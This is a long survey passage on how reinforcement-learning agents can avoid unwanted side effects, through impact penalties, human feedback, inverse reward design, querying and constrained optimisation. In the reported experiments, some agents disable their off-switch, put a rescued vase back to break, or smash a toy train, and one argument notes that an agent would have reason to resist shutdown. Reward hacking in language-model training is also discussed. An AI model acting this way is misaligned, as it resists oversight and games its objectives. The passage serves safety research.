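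The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. In the second environment, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the saved vase is a deviation from the baseline, and the agent is penalised for it at every later step. The agent therefore collects its points and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

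Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the present state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalised only once for saving the vase, when it collects the reward, and has no reason to undo the rescue.

This makes delayed effects hard to penalise. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase falls, skipping the latest action would not save it. Both groups therefore simulate the future from each state, with the agent doing nothing further, and compare the results. The vase breaks in only one simulation, so the agent is penalised when it puts the vase down.

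In the third environment, the agent must move a box to reach its goal. The shortest path pushes the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer one leaves it where the agent can still move it. The table gives the results for discounted relative reachability.

| Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase off the belt | Keeps the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | no | yes | yes |
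| Inaction | yes | no | yes |
| Stepwise inaction | yes | yes | yes |

The unreachability measure failed the box test with every baseline. Neither push could be fully reversed in that layout, because the agent could return the box but would then be on its other side. Both paths therefore carried the maximum penalty.

On a scale where 1 is ideal behaviour and 0 is the bad behaviour being tested, an agent with no impact penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi environment and 0.98 in the vase environment. Those two environments therefore mainly test whether a penalty causes bad behaviour. Only the box environment, where the unpenalised agent scored 0, tests whether a penalty prevents it. Krakovna and colleagues also tried eight values of β for each penalty and kept the one that performed best on a measure hidden from the agent. A designer with such a measure for a real task could use it as the reward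 instead.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five grids, with 30 random auxiliary rewards. Their agent, which planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world, behaved as intended on all five. An ordinary learning agent pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a pacing human and disabled its off-switch. An agent using relative reachability failed the off-switch test and put a vase it had rescued back on the conveyor belt. Turner and colleagues attribute these failures to the method's inaction baseline and to its penalising only losses. They expect it to pass with the baseline and type of penalty they chose for their own agent.

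A version of their method that learned without a model also disabled the switch. This version calculated its auxiliary values as if the agent would act as well as possible from the next step on. If the agent waited, it could still disable the switch at that step, so disabling it immediately seemed to change very little. In their worked example, with their usual discount factor of 0.996, the penalty is 1 instead of 250.

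As few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough for the model-free method to prevent side effects, which supports the idea that abilities to achieve different goals are correlated. However, the agent never finished its task when the penalty weight λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode and with it every auxiliary goal, so the penalty equalled the whole scale and the net reward for arriving was 1 − λ.

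### SafeLife

Those grids have at most dozens of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) uses SafeLife, a set of game worlds with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy cells. Its reward depends on creating grey cells in marked places or removing red cells, but not on what happens to the green cells, whose patterns are often in the way.

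The side-effect score compares where the green cells are at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent. It measures how far the cells would have to move to turn one arrangement into the other. An agent that disturbs nothing scores 0, and each disturbed pattern adds about 4.

Learning 30 random goals is slow in a world of this size, so the researchers used one goal. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning to maximise this reward. It then began its real task, with a penalty for changing how much of the auxiliary reward it could get. The researchers compared this agent with one trained on the task reward alone using PPO, a widely used learning algorithm.

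| Task | Side effects as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green ones nearby | 27.8% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Create grey cells, many green ones nearby | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Each figure is an average of several runs. The penalty sometimes raised the reward, which is surprising because an agent with more to avoid would normally earn less. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn, much as a shaping reward does.

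They also tried a plain penalty for every cell that differed from the start. Agents trained this way caused fewer side effects than agents trained with the paper's own method in the second and third tasks, but earned less reward in all four. The fourth task showed the problem with the starting-state baseline again, in a larger world. Cells kept appearing without the agent's help, and the agent usually wandered about and earned no reward.

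The best figure in the table comes from the one task on which the researchers tuned their settings. When they repeated that task with new worlds and the same settings, side effects were just over half of PPO's, rather than 27.8 percent, and the reward was 98 percent of PPO's. They also evaluated the agents mostly in the worlds where the agents had trained. When every episode took place in a new world, side effects increased, although even the worst version of the method caused fewer than PPO.

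Using four or eight auxiliary rewards did not help as extra rewards had on the small grids, and the researchers could not explain why. The early results support the claim that an agent can avoid damage nobody described to it, but the reduction in damage varies a good deal between tasks.

### Objections and replies

The baselines treat doing nothing as safe, which is reasonable for a cleaning robot but not for a car on a highway. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if the driver does nothing. The stepwise baseline therefore always includes a crash, and spilling coffee in the car is not penalised because it adds nothing to the damage. One could use "follow the road" as the baseline instead, but then someone has to define safe behaviour for each task. Lindner and colleagues regard this as an open problem for any agent that controls something continuously.

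They also argue that people sometimes want an agent to offset its effects. Suppose an agent opens the front door on its way to the shops. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for the future breakage when it opens the door, and closing it doesn't reduce the penalty. Under the inaction baseline, the agent would close the door, but it might also put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.

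Krakovna and others later proposed allowing all offsetting and continuing to reward the agent while the result of its task remains in place. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to protect the result may also be large enough to outweigh the penalty for new damage. The agent would also have a reason to resist being switched off, since it would keep receiving reward after finishing the task. They suggest using a causal model to identify the consequences of the task, and forbidding the agent to undo those consequences but no others. This would be hard to apply to tasks with no single moment of completion.

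A different problem arises in worlds where small actions have large, unpredictable effects, such as one where any movement may change next month's weather. If the penalty compares the world at each step with one in which the agent stayed still, every action has an enormous impact. The agent then either does nothing or, if the penalty is weak enough to let it act, can do real harm. Lindner and colleagues recommend returning to Armstrong and Levinstein's use of probabilities, which leaves out changes that nobody could have predicted, but as of 2021 they knew of no working method that did this.

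Their most serious objection is that the penalty ignores the kind of impact. In their example, an agent runs a chemical plant and is penalised for every kilogram of waste beyond what a shut plant would release. Two reactions give the same output, but one releases ten tonnes of oxygen and the other releases one tonne of poison. The penalty is lower for the poison, so the agent prefers that reaction. Raising the penalty's weight eventually makes the agent shut the plant, and lowering it does not make the agent choose the oxygen.

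Supporters can reply that the auxiliary rewards need not be random. One of them could stand for clean air, and poison would then reduce that reward much more than oxygen would. This is correct, but someone would have to think of clean air, and the approach was attractive because it was supposed to make that unnecessary. An impact penalty probably works best for preventing damage such as breakage, which destroys many kinds of options at once.

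*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) argues that the penalty in attainable utility preservation protects the wrong options. It keeps open what the agent can do, which may differ from what the people around it can do. For example, a robot that blocks a doorway while standing on the side it needs to be on loses none of its own options, but the person behind it is stuck.

The weight λ is also hard to set. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large value and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had already warned against this, because a designer might lower the weight a million times without effect, and the next reduction might take the agent straight from inaction to danger. In SafeLife, a final weight of 0.1 worked well, 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher values stopped it moving. These failures were harmless, but a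 SafeLife designer can restart the game after a mistake.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) instead adjust the weight during use. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller AI models, and penalise an action by how much its scores differ from those of a cautious default. After each action, they update the weight in almost the same way as the Lagrangian method updates its multiplier, using the loss rate the designer will tolerate as the target. They prove that the average loss approaches the target or falls below it, and in tests on programming tasks and text-based games it ended close to the target. The proof assumes that a large enough weight makes the agent fall back on the default and that the default is safe, so the problem of the car on the highway remains. Someone also has to observe the loss,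 which requires deciding beforehand which outcomes count as bad.

### Near misses cost nothing

None of these experiments measured clearance, so the following discussion of whether an impact penalty would keep a robot away from a pillar is an inference from the definitions.

If the robot passes one centimetre from the pillar without touching it, the pillar does not move and the robot can still go everywhere it could go before. The undiscounted relative reachability penalty is zero at every point along the way, as it is on the wide route, so the tight route keeps its three-step advantage.

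Discounting probably doesn't help. It penalises each movement slightly, because some places get further away, and the longer route contains more movements. Turner and colleagues found that strong discounting produced a substantial penalty for moving at all. This acts roughly like an extra penalty for each step, which favours the shorter route close to the obstacles.

A penalty for making states unreachable may not apply even when a robot touches a solid pillar. If the robot scrapes along the concrete and neither is damaged, no state becomes unreachable. An ordinary collision penalty would at least discourage the scrape.

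Breaking a fragile obstacle, by contrast, makes many states permanently unreachable. A robot with imperfect steering has to weigh the chance of that loss, so the impact penalty acts like a collision penalty without anyone having to write one. The clearance the robot leaves also depends on the errors that occur during training.

Relative reachability could also penalise a near miss if it were calculated from the probability of reaching each state. Imagine a grid in which a vase is either intact or broken, so that it is intact in half of all states. When the robot is on the square next to the vase, there is a 1 in 40 chance that a gust of wind pushes it into the vase before it can move away. From that square, the chance of reaching the other intact states is 0.975 instead of 1. Averaged over all states, the loss of reachability is about 0.0125 before anything has broken, and it returns to zero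 once the robot has moved away safely. The definition therefore produces a small penalty for being close to the vase, without anyone having to choose a safety margin.

The penalty for moving next to the vase appears only if the agent's model includes the wind. Krakovna and colleagues calculated reachability on the assumption that every action has only one possible outcome, which makes the square next to the vase as good as any other. The penalty also covers only the risk of damage. When Turner and colleagues tested an agent near a pacing human, the side effect they counted was bumping into the human, which removed the human from the grid. Someone may mind a robot brushing past their shoulder even if they can walk on just as before.

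## The view that people should say which side effects matter

Whether a robot may brush past someone's shoulder depends on who the person is. Neither a map of distances nor a measure of lost options contains that information, so some researchers argue that the agent has to get it from people.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a robot that dirties a rug while pushing a box across a room. If avoiding the rug took ten times as long, some owners might prefer the dirt and others might not. The paper therefore makes the penalty for a side effect depend on the user's tolerance as well as on what the robot does. An impact penalty does not account for such differences, and it also discourages irreversible changes that people want. Krakovna, who helped to develop relative reachability, listed a related open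 question in slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019). She asked whether it is useful to measure side effects at all, or whether an agent can simply learn to avoid them with people's help.

The methods differ in how much help they need from people. The least demanding use evidence that people have already left behind, and the most demanding need someone to watch the robot or rearrange the room.

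### An unbroken vase as evidence

People have usually lived in a room for some time before a robot arrives, so if a vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, they have probably been walking around it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turns this observation into a way of learning rewards.

Suppose that people who don't care about the vase would break it on one walk in 20, and that people who do care would break it on one walk in 1,000. After 100 walks, the vase has a 0.6 percent chance of being intact in the first case and a 90 percent chance in the second. An intact vase therefore favours the second explanation by about 150 to 1. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

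Shah and colleagues describe each state s by a list of features f(s), such as the number of broken vases, and assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of them, θ·f(s). For any weights θ, their algorithm calculates how likely the present state s₀ would be if someone with those preferences had been acting in the room:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past, s₀ | θ), summed over all possible pasts.

It then looks for the weights that best explain s₀, starting from a prior assumption about which weights are likely. The model allows for human error by assuming that people usually choose the better action, and do so more reliably when more is at stake. Finally, the robot maximises a combination of the inferred reward and the reward its designer wrote.

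They compared this method with two impact penalties in small grid worlds. The table shows which agents behaved as intended.

| Test | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door without breaking a vase | yes | yes | yes |
| Reach a door without breaking a moving toy train | no | yes | yes |
| Pick apples, when a basket already holds some | no | no | yes |
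| Keep a train supplied with batteries, unasked | no | no | yes |
| Avoid a vase far from the person's usual route | yes | yes | no |

In the second test, the agent penalized for any change immediately broke the train to stop it from moving. In the fourth test, one battery was missing and the train was running, so the new method inferred that the person was willing to use up batteries.

The last test exposes a gap in the reasoning. The person had no reason to go near the vase, so the unbroken vase was not evidence that anyone cared about it, and the robot walked through it. The robot did better when it did not know where the person had started, because it also considered routes that passed the vase and so avoided the vase.

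Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs hand-chosen features and a complete model of how the world works. It also cannot detect preferences that the world satisfies without human effort, such as the preference for oxygen in the air.

The condition of an object is weak evidence of how much clearance people prefer. A concrete pillar looks the same whether people pass it at two centimetres or at a metre, so its condition does not show which distance they prefer. A worn track in the carpet half a metre away would be better evidence, provided that the designer had included wear among the features.

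### The written reward as evidence

Designers write rewards with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants in those situations, and remain uncertain about everything else.

In one example, a designer expects a robot to meet only grass and dirt paths. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which her reward ignores. Leaving lava out is not evidence that she doesn't mind it, because a reward that forbids lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour in a world without lava.

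If w* stands for the weights the designer really has in mind and w̃ for those she wrote down, the model assumes that

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × the average true reward earned by a robot trained on w̃),

where the average covers only the environment she designed for, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work back from w̃ to the probable values of w*. It then samples some of these values and plans for the worst of them. If the plausible rewards for a square of lava run from −10 to +10, the robot plans as if the square cost it 10.

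Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the reward for maps of 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, then tested robots on maps that were 5 percent lava. The robot using inverse reward design entered the lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements from each square. Both robots did worse when the measurements first went through a classifier trained on familiar terrain. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. For the other robot, the classifier made inference harder, because inverse reward design looks for a reward that is a weighted sum of the raw measurements and the classifier's output is not a simple sum of them.

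Planning for the worst has an obvious cost, which they point out themselves. The robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including a giant pot of gold.

Inverse reward design protects against hazards that were missing from the design environment, so it would also do little for the pillar robot if the designer's own test room had pillars. The method assumes that the written reward works well in the environment it was designed for. If a goal-only reward made the robot skim a pillar there, the skimming would count as evidence that the designer didn't mind it, when she may not have noticed it.

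### Asking before acting

A robot can also ask people which features of its world it may change. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, sort these features into those the robot may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. The robot leaves every feature in the last group unchanged until someone gives it permission.

Asking about every feature would be tedious for the user, so the algorithm first discards questions that could not matter. For example, it doesn't ask about a box that the robot would leave in place whatever the user's answers. The robot may then ask about only k of the remaining features, and must choose them without knowing the answers.

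It chooses by regret. Let C be the set of features that the user would in fact let it change, and let u(q, C) be the value of the best permitted route after the user has answered query q. The maximum regret of q is

MR(q) = max [u(q′, C) − u(q, C)],

taken over every other query q′ of the same size and every possible C. It is the most the robot could lose by having asked the wrong thing. The robot asks the query with the smallest maximum regret.

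Suppose a robot has a 20-metre route that changes nothing. Crossing a rug would shorten the route to 16 metres, and moving a chair would shorten it to 14. Crossing the rug and opening a door would shorten it to 12, but opening the door doesn't help unless the robot also crosses the rug. The robot may ask about two features.

| It asks about | Worst case | Route taken | Route it could have had | Regret |
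|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rug and door | only the chair may change | 20 m | 14 m | 6 m |
| Rug and chair | only the rug and door may change | 16 m | 12 m | 4 m |
| Door and chair | only the rug and door may change | 20 m | 12 m | 8 m |

The robot therefore asks about the rug and the chair, even though the shortest route needs the rug and the door.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh ran 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Their algorithm found queries as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. A simpler greedy method often did equally well when the robot could ask about only one or two carpets. The gap between the two methods was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. In a follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), they considered a robot that knows no safe route. It asks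 as few questions as possible until it finds a safe route or proves that none exists.

Asking people lets a robot learn which side effects matter before it breaks anything. But it can ask only about features that are in its model and that it would change. A robot that passes one centimetre from a pillar changes only its own position, which it is free to change in these experiments, so it would never ask whether one centimetre was enough.

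### Approvals, corrections and demonstrations

Saisubramanian and colleagues assume that the robot knows nothing about its side effects when it starts work. It first collects feedback, then trains a model to predict the penalty in situations without feedback, and finally plans its task again with the predicted penalties. They compared several kinds of feedback, including these:

- **Approval:** the robot asks about actions chosen at random, and the person allows or forbids each one.
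- **Correction:** the person watches the robot work, stops it at an unacceptable action and names a better one.
- **Demonstration:** the person performs the task a few times, and the robot treats any of its own actions that differ as harmful.

With all three, acceptable actions carry no penalty and unacceptable ones carry a fixed penalty.

The tests used two simulated tasks on grids of 15 by 15 squares. In one, the robot pushed a box across floors that it could dirty, with a penalty of 5 for mild damage and 10 for severe damage. In the other, a car could drive through puddles quickly, with a penalty of 1 per move, or slowly, with a penalty of 2. Driving through one quickly splashed water, which carried a further penalty of 10 if a pedestrian was nearby and 5 otherwise. Simulated feedback replaced the person's.

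Corrections needed the fewest samples. Strict approval, which forbade every harmful action, greatly reduced side effects after 500 samples, more than two per grid square. Lenient approval forbade only severe harm, so the robot never learned about mild harm. Demonstrations did not always help, however many the robot received, because they contained no information about places the demonstrator never went.

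None of this worked well when the robot's description of its world left out the relevant feature. A robot that doesn't record what type of floor it is on can't learn to keep off the rug. Its designer has little reason to include the type of floor, because the task doesn't depend on it.

Later methods are designed to learn more from each piece of feedback or to make feedback easier to give. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses both explicit and implicit feedback and reports fewer side effects in four simulated domains. In *CueLearner* (2025), people choose from simple options that indicate how to improve an action. This takes less effort than demonstrating the right action and gives the robot more information than a score.

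*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) adds a signal from an observer's brain activity to a robot's reward, so the observer does not have to give feedback deliberately. The success rate was highest when this signal had a weight of 0.3. With a weight of 0.5, the robot collided least often but also had the lowest success rate. The designer still has to choose a weight, as with a proximity penalty.

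### How much of the task to give up

Saisubramanian and colleagues avoid setting an exchange rate between the task and its side effects. They set a slack δ, the largest loss in task performance that the user will accept, and the robot minimises side effects within it:

minimise the expected side-effect penalty, subject to V* − V(π) ≤ δ,

where V* is the best possible expected return on the task and V(π) is the return of policy π. This reverses the constrained problem described earlier, in which the agent maximises its return under a limit on harm. Here the task has priority, and the researchers consider only side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous.

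The smallest slack that avoids side effects altogether can be found by forbidding every harmful action, solving the task again and measuring how much return is lost.

Suppose people disapprove of every step the pillar robot, again treated as a point, takes within half a metre of the pillar. Forbidding those steps lengthens its shortest path from 10.20 to 10.45 metres, so it needs 25 centimetres of slack, or 2.5 percent of the journey. With that slack, it stays the full half metre from the pillar whether the penalty for a forbidden step is 1 or 1,000. With the proximity penalty, the clearance depended on the weight and always fell a little short of the margin.

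A slack of 15 percent would allow a clearance of about 1.9 metres, but the robot would still choose half a metre, because a wider path removes no further penalty and the method breaks ties in favour of the task. With a slack of 1 percent, the robot could keep a clearance of at most about 23 centimetres all the way round. It might still touch the pillar, because yes-or-no feedback has the same weakness as a limit on the number of steps inside the zone.

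In the grid experiments, avoiding all side effects typically required a slack of no more than 15 percent of the task's cost. If every route causes harm, as when a rug covers the whole floor, no finite slack is enough, so the user has to choose how much slack to allow. The robot will use all of its slack to reduce harm even slightly, which a user might not consider worthwhile.

Their planner enforces the slack one action at a time. It rules out any action that would lose more than (1 − γ)δ of expected return, where γ is the discount factor, so that the discounted losses can't add up to more than δ. This is stricter than a limit on the whole journey, because it can exclude a route that stays within δ overall but loses too much in one step.

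### Changing the room instead

Saisubramanian and colleagues' second method leaves the robot's objective unchanged and lets a person alter its surroundings, which is sometimes easier than teaching the robot what to avoid. The robot shows a few sample runs of its task, from which the person estimates the harm. The person then chooses the change with the greatest net benefit, which is the reduction in the side-effect penalty minus the cost of the change. In one test, moving a vase cost 1 and breaking it carried a penalty of 5, so moving it had a net benefit of 4. The robot then plans again, and the change stays only if the robot can still do its task well enough.

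In the box-pushing task, the simulated helper could choose from 24 possible changes, such as covering the rug with a protective sheet. After at most five sample runs, it found one that prevented all the side effects in cases where the robot could have avoided them. This worked even though the robot's own description of the room left out the rug, an omission that had caused learning from feedback to fail. In a driving task with potholes, ten sample runs were enough if the helper considered every available change, but some harm remained if it considered only four.

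Someone could protect the pillar by putting a low barrier half a metre from it. A robot rewarded only for reaching its goal would then pass close to the barrier instead. However, the robot would be no more careful elsewhere, and the barrier might obstruct other robots or later tasks.

People seem willing to make such changes. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) reports a survey about a household robot and a self-driving car. For the robot, 76.66 percent of participants said they would tolerate the side effect, and 74.45 percent were willing to lay a protective sheet to prevent it. If the same people answered both questions, at least half gave both answers, so people can tolerate a side effect and still care about preventing it. For the car, 92.5 percent were willing to install a sensor that detects potholes and limits the speed. The survey covered only mild harms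 and recorded what people said they would do, and they might do less in practice.

### The quality of people's answers

All these methods depend on what people do or say, and people judge inconsistently. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) asked participants to train a virtual dog by rating each of its moves. They gave the same move an average rating of 9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before and −18.3 if it had behaved tolerably. Similarly, someone might praise a robot for passing two centimetres from a pillar it used to hit. If the learning program treats that praise as a fixed judgement of the distance, the robot will keep passing that close.

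*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) likewise warns against taking rewards and punishments literally, because people give them relative to what they expect. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), a learned reward also reflects people's biases, mistaken beliefs and temporary states of mind. A bystander who is afraid of robots may object when one passes at a distance that would not bother her a month later.

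Designers can try to filter out bad feedback. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each judgement affects a language model's learned reward, and uses this to detect common biases and help raters judge more like experts. *M3HF* (2025) trains groups of agents on feedback of mixed quality and reduces the weight of any feedback after which performance drops or stops improving. That weighting is sensible for advice about how to do a task, but it could backfire for side effects if performance means success at the original task. Staying further from people makes a robot slower, so the program might give less weight to a request to do so.

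Even experts who rate consistently can judge only the harm they notice. A person watching the box-pushing robot sees a dirty rug at once, but may not notice slow wear on the floor underneath. Saisubramanian and colleagues limit their feedback method to harm that appears immediately after an action, and exclude harm from a sequence of actions that can't be divided among the individual steps. Their other method, changing the room, can handle such cases if the person recognises the harm.

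People also don't think of objecting until some harm has happened. Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects* is a public repository of observed side effects, with the place and date of each. It can help later designers, but it comes too late for the people already affected. A similar delay occurs in language models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds penalties for unwanted habits while a model is being trained on a reward learned from preferences. The penalty for unprompted commentary on style began at step 62, and the one for treating the world as a metaphor for human emotion at step 85. The paper reports that the penalised habits became less common than under the learned reward alone. A language model can repeat a bad habit for 60 training steps without hurting anyone, but a robot in a crowded corridor may injure someone before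 a penalty is added.

Advocates of this view can reply that a robot can ask first or practise in a simulator. Both work for hazards that someone has already put into the robot's model. For other hazards, the robot could treat everything unfamiliar as forbidden, but it might then be useless in a room that changes every day.

The person asked about side effects may not be the person they affect. In Saisubramanian and colleagues' driving task, the car's user decides which side effects are tolerable, but it is a pedestrian who gets splashed. A passenger in a hurry might accept a splash that the pedestrian would not. The researchers prevented this in their experiment by setting the larger penalty for splashing a pedestrian themselves. If harm depends on who is affected, the pedestrian should have a say too, but she is unlikely to be available when the car requests feedback.

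## Whether a penalty can do the work of a limit

Once a designer knows which side effects matter, she can assign them a fixed penalty or set a limit on them. Researchers disagree about whether a penalty can replace a limit.

Those who favour a penalty often appeal to Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis, which claims that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If that is true, a designer who is unhappy with an agent's behaviour only needs a better reward. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) argue similarly in *ROSARL*, and add that a separate cost function can be as hard to write as a reward. By contrast, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) claim in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that no fixed set of weights can reproduce certain tasks with limits.

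### Why some price should exist

The best theoretical argument for pricing comes from work on limits. With a penalty λ and a limit d on expected cost, consider the score

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d),

where J_r is the expected return of a policy π and J_c its expected cost, as before. The term λd is a refund for the allowed cost. It is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one is best. A policy that stays within the limit gets back at least as much as it pays, so its score is never lower than its return. For every λ, the best possible score is therefore at least as high as the best return under the limit. If the designer picks the λ that makes the best score as low as possible, any difference that remains is the duality gap.

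Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that this gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy meets the limit with room to spare (Slater's condition).

The proof relies on mixing policies. Suppose an agent flips a coin at the start to choose between policies A and B. Some single policy takes each action in each state as often, on average, as this mixture does, so its return and cost lie halfway between those of A and B. A biased coin gives any other point on the line between them. If the designer plots the best achievable return against the limit, the curve therefore never dips below a straight line joining two of its points. At any limit that leaves some room to spare, she can draw a line that touches the curve there and never passes below it, and the slope of that line is the penalty.

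The theorem doesn't cover the important case in which a designer demands that the robot never hit anyone. Slater's condition requires some policy to stay strictly below the limit, and no policy can have fewer than zero collisions.

### The right value without the right behaviour

Suppose the pillar robot has only two routes. The tight one is 10.3 metres long and leads to a collision on 10 percent of crossings. The wide one is 10.6 metres long and never leads to a collision. The robot loses 1 point of reward per metre travelled, and the designer will accept collisions on at most 2 percent of crossings. The robot can meet that limit with the shortest average path, 10.54 metres, by taking the tight route on 20 percent of crossings and the wide route on the rest.

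| Penalty per collision | Cost of the tight route | Cost of the wide route | Route taken | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 10.6 | tight | 10% |
| 3 | 10.6 | 10.6 | either | anything from 0 to 10% |
| 5 | 10.8 | 10.6 | wide | 0% |

With a penalty of 3, both routes total 10.6, and subtracting 0.06 for the allowed 2 percent leaves 10.54. This matches the best result under the limit, as the theorem requires. But a penalty of 3 gives the robot no reason to prefer one crossing in five to any other mixture. As the penalty rises past 3, the robot switches from always taking the tight route to never taking it.

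The designer also wouldn't know beforehand that the critical penalty was 3. Paternain and colleagues note that there is no straightforward relation between a weight and the cost of the policy it produces, and that finding good weights can be as hard as the learning problem. To calculate the penalty in advance, the designer would need to know the robot's steering errors and the length of every detour, which is much of what the robot is supposed to learn in training.

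This matters less when there is only one kind of harm. The designer can set the penalty to 5, and the robot will always take the wide route. The only loss is 6 centimetres of extra travel per crossing.

Setting penalties too high does not solve the problem when several requirements compete. In an example from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and as much of the remaining time as possible in the corridor between them. It cannot stay in the corridor for two steps in a row. If it chooses at random between its two moves at every step, it spends exactly a third of its time in each place, which is the best it can do.

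The two requirements could instead be written as rewards, with each step in the corridor earning 1 and each step in a room earning that room's weight. But no choice of weights makes the policy the designer wants the only optimal one. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the corridor as often as it can and spends half its time there. If one weight is above 1 and above the other, the agent stays in that room. If both are 1, every policy earns the same.

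Training under a limit has trouble here too, because the Lagrangian method also uses weights. When the agent spends too little time in one room, that room's multiplier rises until the agent moves there, and then the other room's multiplier starts to rise. The agent meets both requirements on average over time, but its policy at any one moment doesn't. A designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy may get an agent that never visits one of the rooms. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore give the policy the current multipliers as an input and keep updating the multipliers while the agent is in use. In a simulation with four regions, which the agent had to occupy for at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of the time, all 100 test runs met every requirement.

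This works well for patrolling rooms. Applied to collisions, it could produce a robot that is careful for a while and then careless, which would meet the limit on average but still endanger passers-by during the careless periods.

The equivalence can also fail if the designer doesn't know exactly how the robot will behave and wants it to meet the limit under a range of conditions. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere between two bounds, and the duality gap is zero only if the bounds coincide. This is probably because the single policy that reproduces a coin flip between A and B depends on the transition probabilities, so a policy that reproduces it under one set of conditions may not do so under another.

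### A penalty that is large enough

A designer who wants as few collisions as possible may not need an exact weight, because any sufficiently large penalty will do. Nangue Tasse and colleagues looked for the smallest one. In their setting, every episode ends either in a safe state, such as the goal, or in an unsafe one, such as lava. They call a policy safe if no other policy has a lower probability of ending in an unsafe state. Their bound on the reward for entering an unsafe state is

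min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/C}.

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step. D, the diameter, is the largest number of steps that any policy is expected to take to end an episode, excluding policies that might never end it. C, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy changes the probability of ending safely. It is taken to be 1 when outcomes involve no chance, and it falls towards 0 as they become more random.

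Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that if the reward for entering an unsafe state is below this bound, every optimal policy is safe. Roughly, a riskier policy can gain at most R_max − R_min on each of D steps, and it raises the probability of the penalty by at least C, so the penalty times C has to exceed D(R_max − R_min).

In the cliff-walking example, suppose a fall ends the episode. Each move gives a reward of -1, and R_max is 0, the reward once the episode is over. The longest route that never repeats a square takes 37 moves, so any penalty above 37 keeps the agent off the cliff. A penalty above 13 is enough, because the agent can reach the goal from the start in 13 moves. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that a penalty smaller than their bound always makes the optimal policy unsafe, which this example contradicts. Their formula gives a large enough penalty, but not always the smallest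 one that works.

For the pillar, the penalty is much too large. Two paths a millimetre apart carry almost the same risk, so C is close to zero and the penalty is enormous. A robot trained with it would take any detour, however long, to reduce the risk even slightly. That suits a designer who puts safety before everything else, but not a designer who would accept one collision in every thousand crossings.

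An agent can't calculate D and C without knowing its world, so the practical version estimates the penalty during training. It records the highest and lowest returns the agent has predicted so far and uses the difference as the penalty. If the agent keeps ending up in the lava, its predicted returns fall and the penalty grows.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this on a Safety Gym task they changed so that any collision ended the episode. They added the learned penalty to trust region policy optimization and compared the result with the plain algorithm, its Lagrangian version and Constrained Policy Optimization. Over ten runs each, the three existing methods earned more reward but often collided, and the learned penalty cut the failure rate sharply. In a separate task with one large hazard between the robot and its goal, the failure rate hardly changed when random actions sometimes replaced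 the robot's own.

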